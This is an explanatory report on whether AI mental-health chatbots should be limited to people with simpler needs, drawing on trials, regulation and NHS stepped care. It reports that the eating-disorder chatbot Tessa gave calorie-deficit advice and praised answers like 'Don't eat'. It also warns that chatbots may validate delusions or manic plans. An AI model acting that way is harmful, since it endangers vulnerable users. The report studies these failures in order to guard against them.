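# Gating AI Deployment by the Complexity of the Population Served

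## What does it mean to limit an AI tool to people with simpler needs?

A population limit is a rule that lets an AI tool serve only people whose needs fall within a stated range. In mental health care, a typical limit would let a chatbot support adults with mild depression but send people with psychosis or thoughts of suicide to a clinician. The reasoning comes from medicine, where evidence that a treatment helps one group of patients does not show that it is safe for another. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is the best-known case of a tool that reached people outside the group researchers had tested it on.

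### The Tessa case

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a program consisting of an introduction and eight text conversations, adapted from an older online course in cognitive behavioral therapy. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, helped fund it. Tessa was rule-based, meaning that it chose among replies the research team had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the intended users as women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. The team screened women through a web survey. A score of 47 or more out of 100 on a scale of weight and shape concerns counted as high risk, and a second questionnaire checked for an existing disorder. The team excluded women who screened positive for a clinical or subclinical disorder and gave them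 referral information, including how to reach NEDA's helpline.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) randomly assigned 700 high-risk women to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. Weight and shape concerns fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation more in the chatbot group, which also had about twice the odds of still being free of a clinical eating disorder at six months. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The participants had a mean age of 21 and about 85% were White, according to MDedge. So the trial supported a modest preventive benefit for young women who were not yet ill.

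The helpline's callers were a different group. WAER's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023) reported that nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in the year before it closed. Contacts had more than doubled since the start of the pandemic, and many came from people who were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency. One volunteer recalled a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents did not believe in eating disorders. NEDA's managers argued that volunteers without crisis training could not take on that responsibility. The helpline was also unable to respond immediately to 46% of first contacts. On March 31, 2023, NEDA told staff and volunteers that it would wind the helpline down and turn to Tessa. It later said that these were separate decisions that readers had conflated. Even so, NEDA was promoting Tessa while closing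 the helpline to which the researchers had referred women too ill to use it.

The software had also changed. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which composes new replies instead of picking them from a script as the old version did. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change; NEDA said it had not been told and would have refused. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

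The generative feature probably doesn't explain all of this, because the scripted version of Tessa also praised harmful answers. Chan and colleagues reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, of whom only 210 had completed the screening survey; the rest arrived through social media. One user, asked when they had felt best about their body, said it was when they were underweight and could see their bones, and Tessa congratulated them on recognizing a moment of confidence. WAER reported that Tessa also praised a user who gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal. The researchers replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and found only minor errors after March 2020. A later commentary, *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, since a proprietary algorithm assessed the tone of each message.

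NEDA offered the tool to people whom the trial had excluded, and the tool was no longer the one tested in the trial. A population limit addresses only the first problem. If NEDA had screened every visitor in 2023, at-risk young women would still have been talking to software that nobody had tested on them, and dieting tips are not safe for that group either.

Researchers have since run separate trials for people with and without eating disorders. A prevention trial for 13- to 17-year-olds again excludes anyone with a clinical or subclinical disorder, according to a registry entry on Veeva. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the Tessa team, has a separate chatbot trial for adults with an eating disorder. That trial excludes people at high risk of suicide, according to Power's *Digital Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, so even the tool meant for ill people has a limit, based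 on urgency instead of diagnosis.

### Severity, acuity, comorbidity and complexity

"Mild" and "simple" cases are different, but proposals for population limits often use the two words interchangeably. Four terms help keep the differences clear.

Severity is how strong a person's symptoms are and how much they impair daily life. Acuity is how urgently the person needs care, for example because of an immediate risk of suicide. Comorbidity is the presence of another illness alongside the main one. Valderas, Mercer and Fortin (2011), in *Research on patients with multiple health conditions*, credit Feinstein with the original definition, which covers "any distinct additional clinical entity" that exists or may appear while the patient has the main disease. Complexity is the combined demand that a case makes on care, including severity, acuity, comorbidity, age and social circumstances. *Multicomponent,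 high-intensity, and patient-centered care intervention for complex patients in transitional care* uses the word in much the same way for people with several chronic diseases, covering the number and severity of their illnesses and the social conditions that affect self-care and access to help.

Severity is the easiest of the four to measure, which probably explains why so many proposed limits rely on it. The usual instrument for depression is the PHQ-9. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams score each of the nine diagnostic criteria for depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Santa Clara County's *Patient Health Questionnaire 9 (PHQ 9)* (2024) lists the standard severity bands with the treatment proposed for each.

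| Score | Band | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | None to minimal | None |
| 5–9 | Mild | Watchful waiting; repeat the questionnaire at follow-up |
| 10–14 | Moderate | Treatment plan; consider counseling, follow-up or medication |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe | Active treatment with medication, psychotherapy or both |
| 20–27 | Severe | Medication at once; fast referral to a specialist if impairment is severe or treatment works poorly |

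The form includes a question about how difficult the symptoms make daily life, but the answer earns no points, so the total score misses part of severity. The score also leaves out psychosis, drug use, age, housing and any history of mania. The ninth item covers suicidal thoughts, but someone who has them nearly every day scores only 3 points for it and can still have a total in the mild band.

Two invented patients show how far the measures can diverge. The first is a 44-year-old accountant who scores 21 on the PHQ-9. She sleeps badly, cannot concentrate and no longer enjoys anything, but she has no thoughts of suicide, no other diagnosis and no history of self-harm. Her employer has given her leave, her husband is at home, and she sees her doctor every two weeks. The second is a 24-year-old man who scores 7. He has bipolar disorder, stopped his medication last month, cut himself ten days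 ago and is sleeping on a friend's sofa. A chatbot that accepts anyone who scores below 15 would turn the accountant away and let him in.

The accountant needs more than a chatbot, as the bottom row of the table shows, but an exercise program on her phone, alongside treatment from a doctor who knows her, would be fairly easy to defend. The young man's score of 7 is much less reassuring than it looks. It may reflect two calm weeks, or a mood rising toward mania, which a depression questionnaire does not measure. His severity is lower than hers, but his acuity and complexity are much higher.

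### Where a limit can act

Law or company policy can limit what the maker may offer by fixing the product's intended use (the purpose for which the maker offers it) and sometimes its indication (the condition and patient group for which a regulator authorizes a medical device). A questionnaire, an age check or a clinician's referral can limit who may start using the product. A limit can also apply during use, when the software or a supervising person detects that someone no longer fits the group the product is meant for and passes them to a human clinician or a crisis service, which is called escalation.

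In the research setting, Tessa had some version of each: a stated preventive purpose, the entry survey, and a crisis module triggered by keywords in a user's message. By 2023 the stated purpose was less clear. NEDA was promoting the chatbot to people already struggling with eating disorders, and WAER described its target group as people with eating disorders who never receive treatment, which is close to the reverse of the trial's criteria. The crisis module depended on users choosing the expected words, and "Don't eat" evidently did not trigger it.

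The three controls are not interchangeable. An entry check assesses a person only once, and the young man above might score 7 that day. Monitoring during use can catch a later decline, but only after the person has begun to rely on the tool. Alison Darcy, the founder of the therapy chatbot Woebot, describes using both in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), a collection of expert responses. Any screening to exclude unsuitable people happened before the first conversation, and when Woebot detected worrying language, it reminded users that it was not a crisis service and directed them to human help.

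How much these limits can achieve depends on whether the chatbot is purpose-built or general-purpose. Makers design and offer purpose-built chatbots, such as Woebot and Tessa, for mental health support or treatment. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are meant for any task, but many people use them for emotional support. The maker of a purpose-built tool can specify a condition and an age range, run a trial in that group, and screen users to check that they belong to it. A general-purpose chatbot has no such group. The same person may use it to draft a cover letter and then to describe a panic attack. An entry questionnaire about depression would make little sense for most users, so limits would have to rely almost entirely on detection during use. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of the therapy chatbot Therabot, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection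 that regulators should clearly separate the two kinds and concentrate on tools marketed with therapeutic claims, while acknowledging that people use the others for the same purpose. That would put the strictest rules on the products whose makers have done the most testing. The collection also cites a 2023 survey in which only 4% of US adults reported using a purpose-built AI mental health tool.

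### Where the proposal comes from

*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024), one of the sources of this idea, sets out a staged path for large language models in psychotherapy and compares it with the development of self-driving cars. It illustrates the stages with cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia. An assistive system collects the patient's sleep diary before a session. A collaborative system drafts a summary and a new sleep schedule, which the therapist checks and adapts. A fully autonomous system delivers the whole course without a therapist reviewing it first.

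The tool becomes more independent along this path, at a pace that depends on the type of treatment. Structured, behavioral treatments such as insomnia therapy or exposure for a specific phobia may come early, and open-ended ones later. The patient's complexity becomes a concern at the autonomous end, where Stade and colleagues doubt whether software can form an adequate picture of people with several overlapping conditions, past or present suicidality, drug use, medical problems and practical complications such as an upcoming court date. They want a tool to stop and refer the person onward when it is not helping or when the case needs more specialized care. Some of their worries concerned the technology of early 2024. For instance, they feared that a model might not retain the fact that a patient owned a gun, though they expected longer memory to ease that problem.

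Stade and colleagues observe that complex presentations are "often the rule" among therapy patients, so a tool restricted to simple cases might suit only a minority of an ordinary clinic's patients. They also note that if software took over the simple cases, clinicians would be left with mostly hard ones, which could speed burnout. They suggest that chatbots could serve as a low-intensity option within stepped care, which starts most patients on the least intensive suitable treatment.

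The idea also draws on professional licensing. A nurse practitioner's scope of practice states which services the nurse may provide, to which patients and with how much independence. Eric Bressman and co-authors proposed a similar license for generative AI in November 2025. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* shows that both specify approved functions, populations and degree of autonomy. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel took up the idea in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would first pass the examinations physicians take, then work under supervision, and then receive a time-limited license for a defined scope in a particular setting. It would hand over any case that fell outside that scope or looked serious. The analogy is useful because it ties population to task and supervision, so the same system might take a history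 from almost anyone but treat only a few. It is weaker in that a nurse can usually tell when a patient is beyond her competence, while whether software can do so is an empirical question.

The third root is a standard of proof. *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025) proposes a framework of evidence, safety, fidelity and legal compliance, adapted from criteria that psychologists wrote in the 1990s for talking therapies. Evidence would consist of at least two randomized trials, or strong single-case studies, in which the tool matches or beats an established treatment. For safety, those studies must show no harm. Fidelity means that the tool does what its designers intended. To check this, expert clinicians would sample several hundred generated conversations and look for appropriate behavior in 80% to 100% of them.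 Legal compliance covers privacy, consent and state law.

The framework's criteria include a separate row for population. Developers must describe the patient groups and settings in which they tested the tool, because a tool that reliably supports people with depression may not do the same for people with psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder or complex comorbidities. This requirement limits the population served only if a regulator, clinic or developer restricts the tool to the groups described.

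The scripted Tessa fell well short of these standards, with one trial against a waiting list, and the 2023 version had no trials. Szoke and colleagues suggest that a tool may need retesting when its underlying model changes, but they don't say how small a change should count. The fidelity threshold also looks too blunt for dangerous situations. An error rate of one in five is a nuisance in a mood check-in but would be intolerable in detecting suicide threats. Stade and colleagues handle this better by grading errors, tolerating a wrong name for a patient's partner but not a missed mention of suicide.

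There are several alternatives to limiting AI tools by population, and they differ on what to restrict. Arthur Kleinman, a Harvard psychiatrist and anthropologist, would limit by severity and risk, restricting AI tools for people with psychotic disorders and anyone for whom suicide is a possible outcome. Daniel Barron, who also contributed to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, would limit by function, so a person with serious mental illness could use a tool for general advice on sleep but not one that makes diagnoses unsupervised. Illinois and some other states ban AI from conducting therapy at all. R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* criticizes this policy for ruling out supervised uses that could help clients. Utah allows the public to use therapy chatbots if disclosure requirements are met, according to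 MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

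## How well do AI tools perform for mild, severe and acute conditions?

Randomized trials show that some therapy chatbots reduce mild to moderate depression and anxiety over a few weeks, although in one large trial a digital workbook did equally well. Evidence for psychosis, mania and suicidal crises is much more limited, mainly because researchers exclude people in those states from trials. The strongest trial result for a severe diagnosis comes from Motivista, a schizophrenia app that is not a chatbot and that patients use alongside a clinician's care.

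### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot that a Dartmouth team trained on therapy dialogues curated by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of 210 US adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave Therabot to 106 participants and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users daily to start a conversation, and for another four they could continue without prompts. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), this was the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot.

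Depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, notes that a drop of 5 points or more counts as clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but the difference between the groups, which is the improvement attributable to the chatbot, was only about 3.5 points. At four weeks, anxiety had fallen by 0.84 standard deviations more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group, and concerns about weight by 0.82. An effect of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. By eight weeks, the difference in weight concerns had shrunk to 0.63.

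At the start, 142 of the 210 participants had major depression, 116 had generalized anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, so at least 69 people had two or three of these conditions. The trial's results give some reason to doubt a rule that would limit AI tools to people with a single diagnosis, although the averages don't show whether people with several conditions did as well as the rest. The trial provides no similar evidence for psychosis, bipolar disorder or acute suicidal crises, because Heinz and colleagues did not test Therabot as a treatment for any of them.

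Trained staff reviewed Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of a safety concern and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The average user sent 260 messages, or roughly 27,600 for the whole group. Staff therefore made about one correction for every 2,100 messages, or one for every eight users. If both kinds of intervention occurred at the same rates in a service with 100,000 users, staff would need to step in about 26,000 times in eight weeks. Heinz told DHInsights that no generative agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, given the range of high-risk situations it might face. The trial tested Therabot under staff supervision, so its results do not show how the chatbot would perform alone.

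The trial's main weakness is its waiting-list comparison group. Participants knew whether they had the app, and that alone can change how people answer a questionnaire. About 27% of participants were also in other treatment, and 17 were receiving both medication and psychotherapy. Roughly 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, so the sample was probably better off than the people who most need free care.

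### Later trials for mild and moderate symptoms

Researchers have since compared chatbots with more than a waiting list. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested Limbic Care, an app that teaches CBT through conversation. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues) tested Kai, which runs inside ordinary messaging apps. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives entry criteria and detailed scores for what appears to be the same trial, with a slightly different count of 977 students. In Sweden, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (*Anna vs. Judith*, 2026) built two AI coaches for social anxiety on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one using CBT and the other using psychodynamic therapy, which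 looks for hidden feelings behind the anxiety.

| Trial | Enrolled | Excluded | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues | 540 US adults scoring at least 9 on the PHQ-9 or 7 on the GAD-7, an anxiety scale that runs to 21 | Self-reported risk of harming themselves or others; frequent drug use; 10 or more units of alcohol a week; current therapy | Digital workbook, 6 weeks | Much more use of the app; similar change in symptoms |
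| Shoshani and colleagues | 995 Israeli students in distress | Severe psychiatric disorder; current psychotherapy | Group therapy or waiting list, 12 weeks | Anxiety fell more than in either group; depression fell more than on the waiting list |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | 102 adults in Sweden with social anxiety disorder | Suicidal intent or plans; a suicide attempt in the last three months; severe depression | Waiting list, 4 weeks | No significant advantage at 4 weeks; psychodynamic coach ahead a month later |

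The Limbic trial gives the strongest reason for caution about Therabot's results. It compared the app with a workbook containing the same lessons and exercises, so the main difference was the conversation. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, yet depression and anxiety changed by similar amounts in both groups. The team included Limbic's own researchers, who had expected the app to do better, so bias in its favor is unlikely to explain the result. People who chose the app's guided therapy sessions improved more on anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The trial had no untreated group, and much of the improvement in both groups may have happened anyway.

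Kai appears to have done better, since anxiety fell by about 2.2 points more on the GAD-7 than in group therapy or on the waiting list. But more than half of that advantage came from other students getting worse. Average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among Kai users, rose from 7.5 to 8.7 on the waiting list, and rose by almost as much in group therapy. Anat Shoshani, who led the research and is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that the study took place during a prolonged period of national stress. Kai may have protected students from that stress. But it is strange that 12 weekly sessions with a psychologist did not reduce anxiety, and this makes group therapy a weak benchmark for Kai.

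The students' symptoms were mild on average, with scores of 7.9 for depression and 7.4 for anxiety, but Kai also seems to have helped the more anxious students. HCPLive reports that 57.9% of Kai users who started with clinical anxiety no longer met the threshold afterwards, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. This counts against limiting such tools to mild cases of anxiety. Like Therabot, Kai had human support. Algorithms flagged signs of acute distress, licensed clinicians reviewed the flags, and EurekAlert! (2026) describes a human support team available around the clock.

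Kai had no effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Shoshani sees this as a limit of digital care, because trauma is often more complex and may need specialized human care. The trial is weak evidence for this view, though it may be right. The students' average score on a short trauma scale was 4.4 at the start, compared with about 4.0 for people their age, which left little room for improvement. Group therapy led by human psychologists had no effect on PTSD symptoms either. A fair test would enroll people diagnosed with PTSD.

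In the Swedish trial, the waiting-list group improved by about half a standard deviation without treatment, which made it hard for either coach to show an advantage. Participants who also had ADHD or autism had poorer outcomes. This finding is more useful for setting population limits, because a severity score would miss the effect of comorbidity. The trial's main safeguard was an entry check. Hlynsson and colleagues did not assess suicide risk during the treatment, and they could not read participants' messages because the app encrypted them on participants' phones. Participants could flag a bad reply for a psychologist to review, but nobody did. That is mildly reassuring, though people do not always recognize bad advice.

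Two smaller trials compared specialized chatbots with general-purpose ones. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot had slightly better results for depression and anxiety, but the differences between the groups were not significant. In *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, a pilot with 60 Afghan women, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) compared standard GPT-4 with a version instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma, and with a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more with the instructed version than in the other two groups. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so a good result for one product does not necessarily apply to another that uses that model.

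Few of these people were clinic patients. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested the chatbot Wysa with people in London who were waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. Of the 2,161 patients screened, 76 joined the trial and 30 of those dropped out. Depression scores changed by about 2.6 points both with and without Wysa. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the 3.5% of screened patients who took part were probably unusually willing to use a chatbot.

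Pooling the trials gives mixed results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants, but essentially none across eight studies of anxiety, the reverse of the pattern with Kai. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), found a smaller benefit for depression (0.26) and a modest one for anxiety (0.19), but neither effect was substantial three months later. Kai's effects lasted three months, though about 35% of students had stopped responding by then, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

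The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, reached a more favorable verdict on a wider group of tools. Its *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025) covers 15 products, from self-guided lessons and activities to platforms that include care from clinicians. Its *Virtual Solutions Depression Anxiety Overview for Policymakers* (2025) concludes that these products reduce symptoms as well as or better than standard treatments such as therapy or medication. The institute's press release specifies that people with mild to moderate symptoms benefit, and warns that some pricing models raise total costs for employers and health plans. The institute's assessment is probably the best independent support for drawing a line at moderate severity. However, it covers digital programs in general, some of them with clinicians involved, so it does not show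 that a chatbot working alone would do as well.

### Psychosis, mania and suicidal crises

None of the trials above tested a chatbot as a treatment for psychosis, mania or a suicidal crisis. A longer study without a control group, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), also concentrated on depression and anxiety, following 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms for up to 12 months. Researchers have good ethical reasons for excluding people in a crisis, but this leaves unknown whether a chatbot would have harmed them or helped them more than no help at all. The exclusions don't prove that chatbots fail severely ill people, but a company cannot use a trial that excluded them to show that its product is safe for them.

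Trials cover severe depression without suicidal intent somewhat better. McFadyen and colleagues set a minimum symptom score for the Limbic trial but no maximum, so someone with a PHQ-9 score of 22 could join if they reported no risk of self-harm. Hlynsson and colleagues, who tested a similar product, excluded people whose main problem was depression with a score of 20 or more. Both teams excluded people at risk of suicide despite setting different limits on severity, which suggests that researchers worry more about acuity than severity.

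Good results for depression might also not carry over to psychosis because the two conditions may call for different responses. Sahab and colleagues got better results by telling GPT-4 to be empathetic and non-judgmental. Someone who feels worthless may benefit when a chatbot takes their feelings seriously without arguing. Responding the same way to someone who believes their neighbors are poisoning them could amount to agreeing with a delusion. In mania, an encouraging reply about a plan to quit work and invest one's savings could do lasting damage within a day. A chatbot could learn to tell these situations apart, but a trial in mildly depressed students does not test whether it has.

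Scenario tests can examine such situations without putting a patient at risk. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* had four generative models respond to 250 scenarios, at four levels of urgency, from prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for PTSD in which patients deliberately return to traumatic memories. It also tested how the models helped with negative thoughts, using 146 scenarios selected by therapists and 29 variants that raised the severity. The concern in the title seems plausible for exposure therapy, because distress is a necessary part of the treatment. A model that responds to every sign of distress with reassurance and a hotline number would interrupt the patient at the point where the therapy is supposed to work. A rule written to protect suicidal users could therefore make a chatbot worse at treating trauma.

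Models seem to do best when someone has already turned the case into a well-defined question. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review of clinical uses, describes a test on bipolar depression, a serious illness, in which a model with access to treatment guidelines picked suitable next steps about as often as expert clinicians and poor ones less often than community clinicians. But the review also cites tests of leading models that found large gaps in consistency and safety, especially when the task involved follow-up over several exchanges or managing a patient's care, which is the kind of work a therapy chatbot has to do.

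Evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. *Psychiatric News* refers to numerous reports of AI agents triggering or worsening symptoms of mental illness. These reports establish that people have become worse while using chatbots, which is enough reason to investigate, but they don't give a rate because nobody knows how many people with the same illness used a chatbot without trouble. Psychiatric records could provide more systematic counts, but a record will mention a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and the conversations could then make the symptoms worse. The record would show only that the chatbot use and the worsening symptoms occurred in the same week.

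Much of the trial evidence also concerns old models. The Limbic trial ended in July 2024. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* used the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo available in October 2023. Even the Swedish coaches were based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025. Newer models may be better at noticing that a user is unwell, but they may also be more convincing when they are wrong. Results from 2023 or 2024 cannot show whether either is true of a model released in 2026.

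### Motivista and schizophrenia

Motivista, also known as CT-155, is the clearest example showing that software can suit more than mild illness. On July 30, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared it for negative symptoms of schizophrenia, which are losses of ordinary function such as a lack of motivation, pleasure or emotional expression. It is a prescription phone app with a 16-week program of lessons, goals, exercises and daily check-ins, intended for adults whose positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, are stable and who are also receiving clinician care that includes antipsychotic medication (FDA, 2026).

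The trial behind the clearance, called CONVOKE, randomly assigned 457 people to Motivista or to a control app designed to require similar daily attention. Participants had moderate to severe negative symptoms, and most had lived with the diagnosis for more than five years. About 80% were unemployed and 64% had an annual income below $25,000. After 16 weeks, scores on an interview measure of motivation and pleasure had fallen by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control app. The 2.6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.0), but the improvement with the control app was still about three-fifths as large as with Motivista. An app-based control is a much stricter test than a waiting list, so in this respect the result is more convincing than Therabot's.

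CONVOKE screened 1,205 people to find its 457 participants. Participants had to have been on a stable dose of medication, in stable housing and out of hospital for 12 weeks. The researchers excluded anyone with prominent positive symptoms, a current episode of depression or mania, or a moderate to severe substance use disorder. They also excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or thought about suicide with a method or intent in mind. The sample was therefore high in severity and low in acuity. Of the two invented patients in the previous section, the participants are more like the accountant with severe but stable depression than the young man who had stopped taking his medication.

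There were few safety problems. Staff recorded adverse events in 7.9% of Motivista users and 11.7% of the control group, and none of the serious ones seemed related to the app. One man's psychosis briefly worsened twice, and his doctors temporarily raised his medication dose while he kept using Motivista. The trial's investigator considered a link to the app possible because of the timing, while the company attributed both episodes to the normal course of the illness. Seven Motivista users and four people in the control group reported suicidal thoughts or behavior during the trial, too few to show whether the app raised or lowered the risk.

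The Motivista trial shows that a severe diagnosis is a poor reason on its own to deny someone software. A limit based on severity would have excluded the trial's patients, even though they would have qualified under one based on stability, supervision and the type of software. The trial does not show that chatbots are safe for people with schizophrenia. Motivista's makers structured its content in advance around set lessons and goals, so it does not hold open-ended conversations in which it might agree with a delusion. Every patient also has a clinician who can act if something goes wrong.

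### Are complex cases where AI does worst?

Evidence from medical diagnosis points against the usual assumption behind proposals to reserve simple cases for AI, which is that software gets worse as cases get harder. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system uses several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents results on two sets of cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The AI's lead was 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones.

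The system's accuracy was almost the same on both sets, and the gap widened because the physicians did worse on the hard one. If that pattern held in practice, a rule sending only easy cases to AI would keep it away from the patients for whom it had the largest advantage over physicians. However, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, points out that specialists or teams from several fields would normally handle cases this difficult, and the study did not include them. The 36% figure is therefore the accuracy of generalists on problems they would usually refer to someone else, and it can't be used to judge how far the system is ahead of the best available human care.

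These results also concern a different kind of complexity from the one that worries psychiatrists. A hard diagnostic case has a rare or confusing cause, but it still has a correct answer that researchers can check. In therapy, a chatbot has to choose hundreds of replies over several weeks, with no single correct answer, and each reply can change what the person does next. A system that correctly identifies bipolar disorder in the first conversation could still miss that the user has stopped sleeping in the fourth week, praise their new business plan, and fail to persuade them to call their doctor. The results also come from a simulation, where a wrong answer harms no one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish outcomes for patients, and that a hospital study is planned.

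Average results can hide rare but serious harms. A chatbot could lower depression scores by 4 points on average but encourage a suicide plan in one user in 500, and it would probably look excellent in a trial. With 106 users, the size of the Therabot group, there is about an 81% chance that the harm would not happen even once. As a rough rule, when researchers see no cases of a harm among *n* users, they can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below 3/*n*, which is 2.8% for 106 users and 0.9% for the 336 people who used Kai. A product with a million users could therefore harm thousands of them at a rate too low for either trial to detect. Excluding people at risk of suicide from trials makes the problem worse, because they are the people most likely to be harmed in this way.

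Larger trials would help, but one big enough to catch very rare harms would be slow and expensive, and the model might be out of date before the trial ended. Developers can look for the worst cases more directly by simulating thousands of conversations with delusional, manic or suicidal users and having clinicians grade the replies. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* took a step in this direction by combining a study of real users with adversarial tests and clinicians' review of the automated safeguards. Even a tool that admits only people with mild symptoms needs such tests, because some users will get worse while using it.

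## What does stepped care show about matching treatment to severity?

Long before therapy chatbots existed, health services had to decide who could start on a light treatment and what to do when it failed. For depression and anxiety, they usually use stepped care, which moves patients to more intensive treatment if the first one fails. England has run it nationally since 2008. The evidence suggests that severity indicates fairly well how much human help someone needs, but is not a good reason to refuse them a simple treatment.

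### How NHS Talking Therapies works

NHS Talking Therapies, called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies until 2023, treats adults with depression and anxiety disorders. People can refer themselves, and a clinician assesses each person before treatment starts. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, updated 2024) sets out which step each patient starts at. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual session limits.

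| | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Psychological wellbeing practitioners, who train in brief methods drawn from CBT | Therapists with postgraduate training in a specific therapy |
| Treatment | Guided self-help, group courses, digital programs | Full CBT, counseling for depression, interpersonal therapy, trauma therapy |
| Length | Up to 8 sessions of 30 minutes | Up to 20 sessions of an hour |
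| Who starts here | Most people with less severe depression, generalized anxiety or panic disorder | People with more severe depression, PTSD or social anxiety disorder |

People with PTSD or social anxiety skip the low-intensity step however mild their symptoms are, because there is little good evidence that low-intensity treatment works for them. For depression, the choice of step depends on severity, but the rule is looser than the table suggests. NHS England recommends high-intensity therapy first for more severe depression but also lists guided self-help and problem solving as options for the same patients. In 2022–23, the average patient with depression as the main problem scored 17.2 on the PHQ-9, in the moderately severe band, so the service as a whole does not treat only mild cases.

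Whether the service accepts someone depends more on acuity and diagnosis. Someone with a clear plan or intent to die by suicide needs a specialist service, but past attempts or passing thoughts of suicide do not rule a person out. Psychosis, bipolar disorder and eating disorders fall outside the service when they are the main problem or are interfering with the anxiety or depression. Under these rules, the accountant from the first section, who has severe but stable depression, would normally start with a high-intensity therapist. The young man with bipolar disorder and a score of 7 would probably go to a specialist team. NHS England also tells clinicians not to base decisions about care on standard risk questions alone, and to write a safety plan with every patient.

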